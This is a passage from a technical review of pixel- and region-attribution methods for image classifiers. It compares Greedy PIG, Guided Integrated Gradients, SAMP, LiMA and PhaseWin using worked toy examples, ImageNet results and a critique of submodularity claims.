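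Another way to test the ranking is to measure the classifier's accuracy when only the highest-ranked pixels are visible. Inception v3 classified 77.2% of full validation images correctly, 73.9% with only the top 10% of pixels visible, and 0.75% with a random 10%. ResNet50's accuracy was 76.1% on full images, 45.1% with the top 10% of pixels, and about 68% with the top 20%. The ranking is far better than chance for both networks. The results can't show whether ResNet50 needs more pixels or the gradient ranks its pixels less well, because nobody has an exact ranking for images of this size to compare with.

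### Where the remaining pixels lie

In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, the subsets were concentrated along the image borders. In a photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels followed the plate and the table behind it. In photographs of a traffic light and a street sign, they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that Inception v3 relies heavily on the background.

Their own CIFAR-10 results weaken this conclusion. With k = 1, the gradient version also produced subsets concentrated at the edges, at least for ResNet18, while exact elimination gave different maps for the same kind of network. The gradient scoring is the likely cause, because each round removed only one pixel and so batching can't explain the difference. The scoring may also have pushed the ImageNet subsets towards the borders.

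Carter and colleagues respond that both algorithms find valid subsets, each confirmed by the classifier. They are right that the border pixels are sufficient. But if two search methods find equally sufficient pixels in different places, a heatmap of the pixel positions partly reflects the search method.

Such effects also occur in exact elimination, where breaking ties at random shifted ResNet20's remaining pixels. On CIFAR-10, the location of the subsets therefore changed with the scoring rule and, for ResNet20, with how ties were broken.

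Another surprising result on ImageNet was that, for Inception v3, the most salient pixels were often among the first removed. Carter and colleagues don't define "salient" in this passage, but elsewhere they use it to describe features that are meaningful to people, and the accompanying pictures show photographs beside the order of removal. On this reading, the finding is consistent with the border-heavy subsets, since the main object is usually near the centre.

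If "salient" instead means that the gradient is large, the sign rule offers a partial explanation, because a pixel is removed early when its large gradient predicts a gain in confidence. Large gradients may also be a poor guide to what matters for the task. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used four image classification benchmarks to test the common assumption that they are a good guide, and found evidence that networks with standard training can grossly violate it. The paper studied only the size of the gradient, whereas BackSelect multiplies the gradient by the pixel value and keeps the sign, so the result applies only indirectly.

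Carter and colleagues infer that the pixels removed early were unnecessary for keeping the confidence high. The network may still have used them in the full image, because they could duplicate evidence in the remaining pixels, as pixel 1 does in the four-pixel example.

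## Keeping the most important pixels first

Greedy PIG works in the opposite direction from Batched Gradient SIS, adding the most important pixels first. PIG stands for path integrated gradients, which Axiotis and colleagues recompute after every batch. In Batched Gradient SIS, a pixel's gradient at the current image could be zero even though removing the pixel would change the decision. Rescoring could not fix this, but averaging the gradient along a path, as Greedy PIG does, helps.

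### The algorithm step by step

Let g(m) = f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b) be the confidence as a function of the mask m. A mask value between 0 and 1 puts a pixel partway between its baseline value and its true one. S is the set of pixels fixed so far.

1. Start with S empty.
2. Score every pixel i outside S by the integral of ∂g/∂mᵢ along a path on which the pixels in S stay at 1 and all the others rise together from 0 to 1.
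3. Record the k highest scores in the attribution map and add those pixels to S. (The paper writes z instead of k.)
4. Return to step 2, for R rounds in total.

The four-pixel example uses f = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄ with k = 1, and ties go to the lower-numbered pixel. The rounds run as follows.

| Round | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Fixed | Confidence with S visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
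| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | – | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | – | 0 | – | 0.1 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | – | 0 | – | – | 2 | 1.0 |

The first row is the ordinary integrated-gradients map, whose top two pixels reach 0.7. Fixing pixel 1 at its true value removes pixel 2's attribution, so pixel 3 comes next, and pixels 1 and 3 together reach 0.9. The full order gives the best set of pixels at every size. With k = 2, the first batch would contain pixels 1 and 2, and the gain at two pixels would disappear.

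Greedy PIG is also less sensitive to the formula used for a redundant pair. It fixes pixel 1 and then pixel 3 for all four versions in the previous section's table, while Batched Gradient SIS kept the best pair for only two. Integrated gradients give pixels 1 and 2 a score of 0.35 each for m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, 1 − ReLU(1 − m₁ − m₂) and the evenly split maximum, because the path includes the part where the confidence is still rising. If the software passes the whole gradient of the maximum to pixel 1, that pixel scores 0.7 and pixel 2 scores 0.

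### Marginal gains and shared credit

The most direct way to choose the next pixel would be by marginal gain, the rise in confidence when that pixel alone joins S. In Lemma 4.3, Axiotis and colleagues show that an integrated-gradients score differs from the marginal gain by a term in the cross-derivatives of g. Writing g(S) for the confidence with only S visible, the relation is

scoreᵢ = [g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S)] + ∫₀¹ ∫₀^α Σⱼ ∂²g/∂mᵢ∂mⱼ dβ dα,

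where j runs over the other pixels outside S, and the cross-derivative belongs to the mask with pixel i at α and those other pixels at β. It measures how the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j appears. Redundant pixels have a negative cross-derivative, since each matters less once the other is there, and pixels that work only in combination have a positive one.

For the redundant pair 0.7·(m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂), pixel 1 has a marginal gain of 0.7 and an extra term of −0.35, which add up to the same score of 0.35 as before. The extra term helps with f = 0.9·m₁·m₂ + 0.1·m₃, the earlier example where forward search failed. Pixels 1 and 2 have no marginal gain, but their integrated-gradients scores are 0.45 each, compared with 0.1 for pixel 3, so Greedy PIG picks the pair first. It can therefore detect a joint effect before either pixel is in place, which Carter and colleagues had described as the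 advantage of backward search.

The sum runs over every pixel not yet fixed. A photograph can have 50,000 of these in the early rounds, so the extra term may easily outweigh a single pixel's marginal gain. As S grows, the sum gets shorter, and for the last remaining pixel the score equals the marginal gain.

The lemma requires a function with second derivatives. A ReLU network has kinks where these don't exist, and much of the interaction between pixels can occur there. The result therefore holds only for a smooth approximation of such a network.

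By Lemma 4.4, introduced in the first section, features that enter the model only through their maximum share the credit equally. Axiotis and colleagues use this lemma to explain why one-pass integrated gradients select redundant features and why it helps to fix one feature before rescoring the others.

Greedy PIG can still fix the wrong pixels first when equal division splits credit among many copies. Suppose ten interchangeable pixels, instead of two, carry the 0.7 in the example. Each copy now scores 0.07, less than the two weaker pixels, which score 0.2 and 0.1. Greedy PIG fixes those two first and reaches a confidence of only 0.3, whereas any one copy plus the 0.2 pixel would reach 0.9. Rescoring doesn't prevent this because it removes the remaining copies' credit only after one copy is in S, which doesn't happen until the third round. Exact backward elimination would discard nine of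 the copies first and then keep the right pair. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often carry similar evidence, so large groups of near-copies are plausible, although they are unlikely to be perfectly interchangeable.

### One gradient per round

Sequential Gradient is a version that reduces computation by replacing the integral with a single gradient at the current partial image, where the pixels in S have their true values and all others are at the baseline. Ranking then takes R gradient calls instead of R times the number of integration steps. It is close to Batched Gradient SIS run forwards.

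The starting point matters because redundant pixels hide each other's effects at the full image, where the confidence is often on the flat part of its curve, but not at the baseline image. For m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂ and for the ReLU formula, the first gradient gives pixels 1 and 2 a score of 0.7 each, and fixing pixel 1 lowers pixel 2's score to 0. The shortcut therefore finds the best order for both formulas.

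Sequential Gradient handles joint effects poorly. The gradient of 0.9·m₁·m₂ + 0.1·m₃ at the baseline is zero for pixels 1 and 2, so the method picks pixel 3 first, as a search by marginal gain would. A mostly blank image may also be far from the network's training data, and the first choices depend entirely on gradients there. Greedy PIG instead averages gradients over images with more and more of the content visible.

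### Results on ImageNet

Axiotis and colleagues tested Greedy PIG on 1,466 ImageNet images with MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. They ran Greedy PIG for 100 rounds of 20 integration steps each, and ordinary integrated gradients for 2,000 steps in a single pass. Both methods used 2,000 gradient calls, so the difference in their results can't come from extra computation. Greedy PIG can still take longer to run, because its rounds have to run one after another.

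The main measure was the area under the softmax information curve, which, like the insertion curve, tracks the probability of the class as pixels are revealed in order of importance. Greedy PIG scored 0.8486. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, came second with 0.4433, followed by integrated gradients with 0.2639 and Guided Integrated Gradients with 0.2623. On ResNet50, a larger network, Greedy PIG scored 0.9262 and integrated gradients 0.3944.

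These gaps are very large for attribution methods, but the curve favors methods that reach high confidence from few pixels, which is what each round of Greedy PIG is designed to produce. The same paper includes a pointing game, which is less closely tied to that objective. It combines several images into a grid and checks whether the attribution for a class falls on the image of that class. Greedy PIG again scored higher, with an accuracy of 0.83 against 0.66 for integrated gradients. The margin is much smaller than on the curve, and the test used only 25 grids.

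The ranking rule may have enlarged the gap on the softmax curve. Pixels entered in order of absolute attribution, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class entered early, as if it were strong evidence for it. A small linear model shows the possible damage:

f = 0.5·m₁ + 0.2·m₂ − 0.3·m₃ + 0.1·m₄.

Integrated gradients give these four coefficients as scores. Adding the pixels by signed score, in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, gives confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, which average 0.625. Adding them by absolute score, in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, lowers the average to 0.4, although the scores are correct.

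Greedy PIG would lose just as much on this model, because the pixels don't interact and so rescoring doesn't change their scores. On a real network, the penalty depends on how many large negative scores a method's map contains, so a method whose highest recorded scores are mostly positive has an advantage under this rule. Ranking every method by signed scores would separate this effect from the benefit of working in rounds.

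### Scores from different rounds

Greedy PIG's map has a second problem, which affects the colours more than the selection of pixels. The map keeps only k scores from each round, and scores from different rounds are not on a common scale. Within one round, the scores of all the free pixels add up to f(x) − g(S), the confidence still missing from the partial image. This total changes from round to round, and it is negative if the partial image already has a higher confidence than the full one.

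In the four-pixel example, the recorded scores are 0.35, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.65 although the confidence rises by 1.0. Pixel 1 raises the confidence by 0.7 when it enters but is recorded at half that, because it was scored in a round where it still shared credit with pixel 2. The error goes the other way for pixels that raise the confidence only together. With f = 0.9·m₁·m₂ + 0.1·m₃, pixel 1 gets 0.45 in the first round and pixel 2 gets 0.9 in the second. Pixel 2 then looks twice as important as pixel 1, although the two are equivalent, and the map sums to 1.45. Sorting the pixels by recorded score can also give a different order from the one in which the rounds fixed them.

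In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a similar forward method, Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP), whose scores sum to the change in output if the steps are small enough. At each step, SAMP computes one gradient at the current image and multiplies each entry by the pixel's remaining distance to its true value. It then moves the s pixels with the largest products towards their true values and credits each with its gradient times the distance moved. With small steps, the four-pixel example gets 0.7, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so pixel 1 now has its full contribution and the map sums to 1.0.

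The improved version, SAMP++, limits the total movement in each step and averages the gradient with earlier ones, so the search is less likely to follow a poor local choice. Zhang and colleagues deliberately favour uneven maps. They prefer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which has the same total, arguing that it picks out the indispensable features. When pixels are redundant, this preference hides that one could replace another.

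On 100 ImageNet images with ResNet50, the insertion area was 1.116 for SAMP++, 0.984 for SAMP, 0.725 for integrated gradients and 0.699 for Guided Integrated Gradients. (Areas above 1 mean the curves don't show plain probabilities.) Zhang and colleagues ranked pixels from highest to lowest attribution, without taking absolute values. SAMP++'s lead over integrated gradients is substantial, but proportionally far smaller than Greedy PIG's on the same type of network. The two studies measured different curves on different images, so the comparison is only weak evidence that ranking by absolute value contributed to Greedy PIG's larger lead.

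Their most useful experiment for the present question varied the direction of the path.

| Path used by SAMP | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| From the image to the baseline | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| From the baseline to the image | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both, with the scores added | 0.159 | 1.056 |

Each direction clearly beat the other on the curve it resembles. SAMP run from the image to the baseline even had a lower insertion area than one-pass integrated gradients. A forward method's lead on an insertion-type curve is therefore weak evidence that it would also do well on deletion, and Axiotis and colleagues' main result uses an insertion-type curve.

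Smaller steps made the credits add up more accurately but did not reliably improve the curves. When the limit on movement fell from a tenth of the total distance to a two-hundredth, the deletion area worsened from 0.159 to 0.279. The insertion area rose at first and then fell to 0.939. Zhang and colleagues call the effect on these measures insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% increase in deletion area.

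*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) puts scores from different steps on a common scale more directly. Its method, SIGMA, starts from the full image and repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly, in randomly chosen directions that lower the confidence, until the confidence falls below 1%. It rescales each step's gradient map so that the entries sum to the drop in confidence at that step. SIGMA needs no baseline, but it doesn't remove pixels in the sense used here, because the final images are noisy versions of the original that people can still recognise. A single step can also dominate the map, because the rescaling divides by the sum of the gradients, which is close to zero when positive and negative entries nearly cancel.

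*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the problem more generally. At each step it divides the change in output among the features using non-negative weights that sum to 1, and it examines which weights are best. Such weights avoid division by a small sum, but they give all features in a step scores of the same sign, even when the features affect the output in opposite directions.

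### Guided Integrated Gradients

Guided Integrated Gradients also recomputes gradients as pixels change, but it moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) designed it to remove the speckled noise that ordinary integrated gradients leave on irrelevant parts of an image. They attribute part of this noise to the straight path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changes over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there remain large. These gradients point in directions that have little to do with the path, and they don't cancel out because they are similar from step to step.

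The ideal path would minimise the total absolute contribution

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα| dα,

where γ(α) is the image at point α of the path. The signed contributions always sum to f(x) − f(b), whatever the path. Lowering the absolute total therefore removes positive and negative contributions that offset each other.

Finding this path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Kapishnikov and colleagues approximate it greedily:

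1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their true values, take the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move those features towards their true values, by an amount that uses up an equal share of the total distance at each step.
4. Add each feature's gradient times its movement to its score, and repeat until the image is complete.

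Guided Integrated Gradients doesn't rank pixels by the order in which they reach their true values. A pixel can move towards its true value over several separate steps, and its score is the total from all of them. In Greedy PIG, a pixel changes to its true value all at once and stays there, and its score comes from one round. Greedy PIG's partial images also contain the strongest evidence found so far, while in Guided Integrated Gradients that evidence doesn't appear until near the end.

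It also still treats redundant pixels equally, which Greedy PIG is designed to avoid. In the four-pixel example, pixel 4 moves first, then pixel 3, then pixels 1 and 2 together. The scores are again 0.35, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, and the top two again reach 0.7. The confidence only rises, so there is no noise to remove.

Sarpong and Commey write that the adaptive path gives up symmetry, the property that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that the path preserves it. Two interchangeable features with the same value have the same gradient, so the rule moves both or neither, and they stay equal along the whole path. The proof is correct, and the pseudo-code also moves tied features together. Sarpong and Commey also reverse the step rule, saying that the steepest features move first.

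In Kapishnikov and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, Guided Integrated Gradients agreed better with human annotations of where the object is. With MobileNet v2, the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well scores separate object from background, rose from 0.629 to 0.705. The area under the softmax information curve rose only from 0.402 to 0.423. Axiotis and colleagues later found no gain on the softmax curve for the same type of network (0.2623 against 0.2639). The values differ too much between the studies to compare directly, but both sets of results are consistent with a method that cleans up the map without looking for a small set of sufficient pixels.

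Another test used closed paths, which start and end at the same image and pass through two random points. Averaged over all possible paths, every feature's score should be zero, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. On the three networks, the squared error was about four to five times lower for Guided Integrated Gradients than for ordinary Integrated Gradients. This is weaker support than it seems, because a method designed to keep absolute contributions small will tend to score closer to zero on any such test.

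The adaptive path can move far from the straight one, through images unlike any photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with anchors, points on the straight path that the adaptive path must pass through. Agreement with annotations was best without anchors on natural images, but retina scans needed them. On those scans, the score was 0.833 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.619 for the guided version without anchors and 0.863 for the guided version with 20 anchors.

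### Newer paths

Anchors are a compromise, because they pull the path back towards the noisy line it was meant to avoid. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, apply the low-gradient-first rule to a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels. The description comes from a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. At each step, the method moves the numbers with the smallest gradients towards their values for the full image, rebuilds a picture and measures the classifier's gradient at that picture. Changing one number alters many pixels together, so the intermediate pictures should look more natural than images with a scattered tenth of their pixels switched on.

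Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a small step of Guided Integrated Gradients leaves the set of natural images. Their argument that this drift accumulates is weaker, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the distance and the steps could partly cancel. The guarantee for their own path assumes an autoencoder that reconstructs every natural image perfectly. Real autoencoders don't, so the last step has to jump from the reconstruction to the actual image. Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier path methods on several datasets and classifiers, but their map also depends on the autoencoder, so an odd highlight could come from either the autoencoder or the classifier.

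Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, drop the guidance. They use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple patterns, to separate the difference between the image and the baseline into components. They then add the largest components first, so that the broad structure appears before the detail. The method is one-pass because the classifier does not influence this order.

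These successors mostly change the path, but none of the three path changes in this group fixes whole pixels and then rescores the others. SequentialIG is also a different method from Sequential Gradient, despite the similar name. It gives each word of a text its own path while the other words stay in place. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), it took about ten times as long as integrated gradients (4.66 seconds per text against 0.45) and did better on only one measure, on one of four datasets. Because every other word stays visible, it has the same difficulty with duplicates as occlusion, which extra computation alone does not remove.

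## Searching over image regions instead of pixels

Exact rescoring becomes practical for photographs if a method first groups the pixels into n regions and adds or removes each one as a whole. Ranking 49 regions takes 1,225 tests, compared with about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224×224 image. The search uses only the model's output, so it avoids the errors of gradient estimates and works on models whose internals the user can't see.

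### What the partition decides in advance

A region is a batch of pixels, usually neighbouring ones, that is fixed before the search begins. The most common regions are superpixels, small patches of similar colour produced by algorithms such as SLIC and its variant SLICO. Batched Gradient SIS instead picks a new batch by score in every round, from anywhere in the image.

Pixels in the same region always share a rank, so a map built from n regions has at most n ranks. If two redundant pixels share a region, they enter together and the search can't show that one was unnecessary. If a region contains both pixels that support the class and pixels that count against it, the search measures only their net effect.

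How an image is divided into regions can change the results considerably. Chen, Liang and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2025) tested their method, LiMA, on 5,000 ImageNet images with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. With about 49 SLICO superpixels, the deletion area was 0.093 and the insertion area was 0.744. With regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, the deletion area about doubled, to 0.191, and the insertion area fell to 0.715. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the regions were too big.

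Smaller regions aren't always better, though. *Less Is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with nearly the same title and some of the same researchers, tried square patches on 600 bird photographs. Going from a 7×7 to a 14×14 grid improved the deletion area from 0.106 to 0.085 but worsened the insertion area from 0.690 to 0.581.

### Greedy selection with a four-part objective

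The 2024 method normally groups patches by importance instead of position:

1. Divide the image into N×N square patches and score them with an existing attribution method.
2. Sort the patches by score and put every d consecutive patches into one region.
3. Start with an empty set S. For each region outside S, compute the objective with that region added.
4. Add the region that gives the highest value, and return to step 3 until S has the desired size.

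For the bird photographs, N was 10 and d was 4, which gives 25 regions. Each region is a batch chosen by score, as in Batched Gradient SIS, but the scores are computed only once, before the search. If the first map groups a crucial patch with useless ones, the search can't separate them later.

The objective is the sum of four terms. All except the confidence term use features, the numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it.

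- Consistency is the similarity between the target class and the image with only S visible. (For faces, the full image's features replace the class.)
- Collaboration is 1 minus the same similarity for the image with S removed.
- Confidence is 1 minus the uncertainty that a separately trained network reports for the image with only S visible.
- Effectiveness adds up each selected region's distance to its nearest neighbour in S, measured between their features, so it rewards variety.

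Consistency measures whether the regions are sufficient for the decision, and collaboration measures whether they are necessary.

The confidence term penalises sets of regions for which the network's prediction is uncertain, since a mostly blank image may be unlike anything in the training data. The term helps only when its weight is small. In the bird test, leaving it out lowered the insertion area from 0.726 to 0.717, but giving it 20 times its normal weight lowered the area to 0.598. Used alone, it gave only 0.346, as expected, because it rewards evidence for any class and not specifically for the one being explained.

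Chen and colleagues started from several one-pass maps, and the search improved all of them. The best results came from HSIC-Attribution, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the model's output. On the birds, the search raised its insertion area from 0.684 to 0.726 and lowered its deletion area from 0.065 to 0.061. On a set of celebrity faces, the insertion area rose only from 0.569 to 0.575.

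Much of this performance depends on the initial map. When each patch of the 10×10 grid was its own region, the insertion area on the birds was 0.616, below that of the one-pass map. Separate patches did better on misclassified birds, where the aim was to find regions that raise the confidence in the correct class. The highest confidence reached averaged 0.524 with separate patches, 0.451 when the initial map grouped the patches, and 0.249 with the one-pass map alone.

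### Balancing sufficiency and necessity

The two main terms can favour different regions. Let V be the set of all regions and g(S) the model's response when only S is visible. Without the smaller terms, the objective is

F(S) = λ₁·g(S) + λ₂·[g(V) − g(V∖S)],

where V∖S contains the regions outside S. The first part rewards a set that is sufficient, and the second a set whose removal does damage.

We can treat the four pixels of the earlier example as regions, with g = 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) + 0.2·m₃ + 0.1·m₄. The weights alone change the order that an exact greedy search finds.

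| λ₁ : λ₂ | Order found | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.9 | 0.625 |
| 20 : 5 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0.875 | 0.475 |
| 1 : 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.825 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, region 2 ranks second, because the decision fails only when both copies are removed. Despite rescoring, the search returns the same order as one-pass integrated gradients.

Equal weights also don't distinguish redundant regions from regions that must be present together. Replacing 0.7·max(m₁, m₂) with 0.7·m₁·m₂ leaves F equal to 0.7·m₁ + 0.7·m₂ + 0.4·m₃ + 0.2·m₄ on every set. A search guided by F alone therefore can't tell the two cases apart, although a collection of sufficient input subsets can.

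### LiMA ranks from both ends

LiMA keeps the four terms but gives consistency a weight of 20 and collaboration 5. Confidence and effectiveness get 0.05 and 0.01, so they matter little. LiMA no longer needs an initial map, since its regions come from superpixels or outlined objects. It also saves computation by filling the top and the bottom of the ranking together:

1. Test every unranked region by adding it to the top list, and append the one with the highest objective.
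2. From the same tests, shortlist the regions with the lowest values, eight by default.
3. Test each shortlisted region together with the regions already in the bottom list. Put the one with the lowest objective at the front of that list, so that the first region chosen ends up last in the final ranking.
4. Repeat until no regions remain. Once eight or fewer are left after step 1, only the top list grows.

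With 49 regions, this puts 29 in the top list and 20 in the bottom one. It takes 805 tests instead of 1,225, and Chen and colleagues report that it runs 1.6 times as fast as ordinary greedy search. The number of tests still grows with the square of n, because each round tests every unranked region. A region in the bottom list is never tested again, so it can't move up even if later additions make it important.

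On ImageNet with ResNet-101, LiMA reached an insertion area of 0.654 and a deletion area of 0.057. The 2024 method scored 0.506 and 0.064, and the one-pass method RISE scored 0.492 and 0.110. LiMA took 5.0 seconds per image and RISE took 0.8. The gain over the 2024 method can't be credited to the two-ended search, because LiMA also changed the partition and the weights.

LiMA's colours should be interpreted with caution. The first region gets a fixed score, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in the sum of consistency and collaboration. A region that doesn't change this sum therefore gets the same colour as the region before it, while one that contributes a lot gets a much lower score. In the four-region example, with weights 20 and 5, the order is 1, 3, 2, 4 and the score drops by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2 between successive regions. Region 2 ends up 1.1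 below region 1, although the two are interchangeable.

### PhaseWin rescores only the promising regions

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, save more tests by not rescoring every region after each choice. They use the two-part objective with equal weights. The gain of a region r is F(S ∪ {r}) − F(S), the amount by which it raises the objective when it joins S. The search runs in phases:

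1. Compute the gain of every remaining region. The region with the highest gain, called the anchor, joins S, and its gain Δ becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Set two thresholds, ρ_sel·Δ and a lower one, ρ_del·Δ. Regions at or above the higher threshold enter a pool. Regions at or below the lower one are discarded, and those in between wait for the next phase.
3. Sort the pool by the gains from step 1 and move the top ω regions into a window. The others queue behind it.
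4. Recompute the gain of one or more regions in the window, now that S has grown. If a new gain is less than a set fraction θ of the reference, end the phase.
5. Otherwise accept the region into S and update the reference, or defer the region to allow some exploration. Refill the window from the queue and return to step 4.
6. When the phase ends, return to step 1 with the regions that are still waiting.

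In the four-region example, the first scan gives gains of 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and region 1 becomes the anchor. Suppose ρ_sel = 0.5, ρ_del = 0.1 and θ = 0.5. The thresholds are then 0.35 and 0.07, so regions 2 and 3 enter the pool and region 4 is left for the next phase. The window tests confirm the gains of regions 2 and 3, so the search accepts both. The second phase tests only region 4. The search takes seven tests in total and gives the same order as full greedy search, which takes ten.

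The old gains stay correct here because F is a plain sum. On a real classifier, they can go out of date within a phase. The window detects a gain that has fallen, but if the gain of a region outside the window has risen, only the next scan will detect it.

The printed algorithm gives discarded regions no rank, though a full ranking must include them, presumably at the bottom. It also doesn't return unaccepted pool regions to the search, although according to the text, ambiguous ones go to later phases. If the highest gain in a scan is negative, both thresholds lie above every gain, and the algorithm discards all the remaining regions at once.

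### PhaseWin against full greedy search

Gu and colleagues compared the two searches on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of three models. They requested 50 regions per image from SLIC. Each test needs two model runs, one with S visible and one with S removed, so full greedy search over 50 regions should take 2,550 runs. The reported average is about 1,740, which corresponds to roughly 41 regions, so SLIC probably often returned fewer than 50.

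| Model | Search | Model runs | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Greedy | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 1,737 | 0.653 | 0.065 |
| CLIP RN101 | PhaseWin | 951 | 0.598 | 0.067 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 1,744 | 0.793 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-101 | PhaseWin | 908 | 0.767 | 0.156 |

PhaseWin used a little over half the runs and lost 3% to 8% of the insertion area. It did clearly better than the one-pass methods on both measures. On CLIP ViT-L/14, HSIC-Attribution reached an insertion area of 0.676 with 1,536 runs, and RISE reached 0.636 with 5,000. These curves favour methods that search directly for good scores on them, as a later section explains.

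The losses were larger on misclassified images. PhaseWin kept 93% of greedy search's insertion area for the wrong class the model chose, using about 1,010 runs, and 87% for the correct class, using about 950 runs.

The comparison doesn't include LiMA's two-ended search, which would need about 1,180 runs for 41 regions by the count above. PhaseWin therefore probably saves much less computation compared with that search than compared with full greedy search. The difference in quality is unknown.

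PhaseWin's average loss comes largely from a minority of images. Greedy search beat it by more than 10 percentage points of insertion area in 13.1% of 27,000 comparisons, and these made up 53.7% of greedy search's total lead across the comparisons it won. Gu and colleagues attribute such cases to overly fine partitions and show that coarser regions closed most of the gap on the three worst examples, but three examples are too few to establish the cause for thousands of images. In these cases, a region's gain changes as other regions are added. Full rescoring should matter most then, so the losses also show what PhaseWin gives up by rescoring less.

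### Is the cost linear?

Gu and colleagues claim that PhaseWin reduces computation from quadratic to linear in n. Their direct test used Grounding DINO, an object detector, with fixed settings.

| Regions | PhaseWin runs | Greedy runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 537 | 2,549 |
| 64 | 707 | 4,133 |
| 100 | 1,193 | 10,100 |

Doubling the number of regions multiplied PhaseWin's runs by 2.2 and greedy search's by almost 4, so PhaseWin's growth was close to linear. However, the main detection experiments used a wider window and a stricter stopping rule for 100 regions than for 50. PhaseWin's runs then rose from 537 to 2,853, a factor of 5.3, though it still needed far fewer than greedy search. The near-linear growth therefore depends on keeping the settings fixed, and the test doesn't include results on how this affects the quality of the ranking.

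No matching test exists for image classification, where the measured saving averaged a factor of 1.83. The saving also varies with the model. For Florence-2, another object detection model, PhaseWin needed 2,184 runs with 50 regions, only 14% fewer than greedy search.

### Submodularity and the greedy guarantee

Greedy search can miss the best set, so several researchers have looked for a guarantee that it comes close. The classical one applies to submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. Adding an element e to a small set raises such a function at least as much as adding it to a larger one:

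F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T), whenever S is part of T and e is outside T.

The function max(m₁, m₂) is submodular, because the second element adds nothing once the first is present. The product m₁·m₂ isn't, because the second element adds more after the first than it does alone. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if F is submodular, starts at 0 and never falls when an element is added, then k greedy choices reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of size k.

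Submodularity would also make it safe to reuse old gains. A region's gain could not rise as S grew, so its old value would be an upper limit, and a search could skip re-evaluating any region whose limit was below the best current gain. If gains can rise, this shortcut can miss the region with the largest gain.

The 2024 paper claims both submodularity and the 63% guarantee for its four-part objective, but the proof doesn't support this. For three of the terms, the proof assumes that regions are so small that adding one to a small set or a large set gives about the same gain. Submodularity requires the gain on the small set to be at least as large, and an approximation can't show that. The regions also aren't that small, since with 25 regions each one covers 4% of the image.

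The proof for the effectiveness term fails too. Suppose two selected regions have features at right angles. Their cosine distance is 1, so the term equals 2. Adding a third region halfway between them, at a distance of 0.29 from each, lowers the total from 2 to 0.88. If the set also contains a near-copy of each of the first two regions, the total starts near 0 and the same addition raises it to about 0.29. The gain is larger on the larger set, so the term isn't submodular.

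In describing LiMA, Chen and colleagues make neither claim. They state that regions can reinforce or interfere with one another and that the objective isn't submodular in general, and they judge the search by experiment.

Gu and colleagues go further and prove that the two-part objective with equal weights can be submodular only if it is additive, meaning that each region always contributes the same amount. With both weights equal to 1, the definition of F gives

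F(S) + F(V∖S) = 2·g(V)

for every set S. It follows that a region's gain when it enters first, into an empty image, equals its gain when it enters last. If gains can only fall as the set grows but must end where they began, they can't change at all. Greedy search would then be pointless, because a single pass would find the same ranking.

If three regions each contain a copy of the same evidence, so that g = max(m₁, m₂, m₃), adding them one at a time raises F by 1, 0 and 1. The first copy makes the set sufficient, the second changes nothing, and the third leaves no copy outside the set. The third gain is larger than the second, so F isn't submodular even though g is.

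With only two copies, both gains are 1. More generally, interactions between pairs of regions cancel out in F unless a third region affects them. Rescoring therefore changes the equal-weight ranking only when interactions involve at least three regions.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't cover LiMA's unequal weights or the extra terms in the 2024 objective. The broader objection is that g itself isn't submodular when regions work only in combination. Gu and colleagues support this with Florence-2's response curve on one image, where later regions added more than earlier ones. Greedy gains can't rise this way if the function is submodular.

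### The assumptions that replace it

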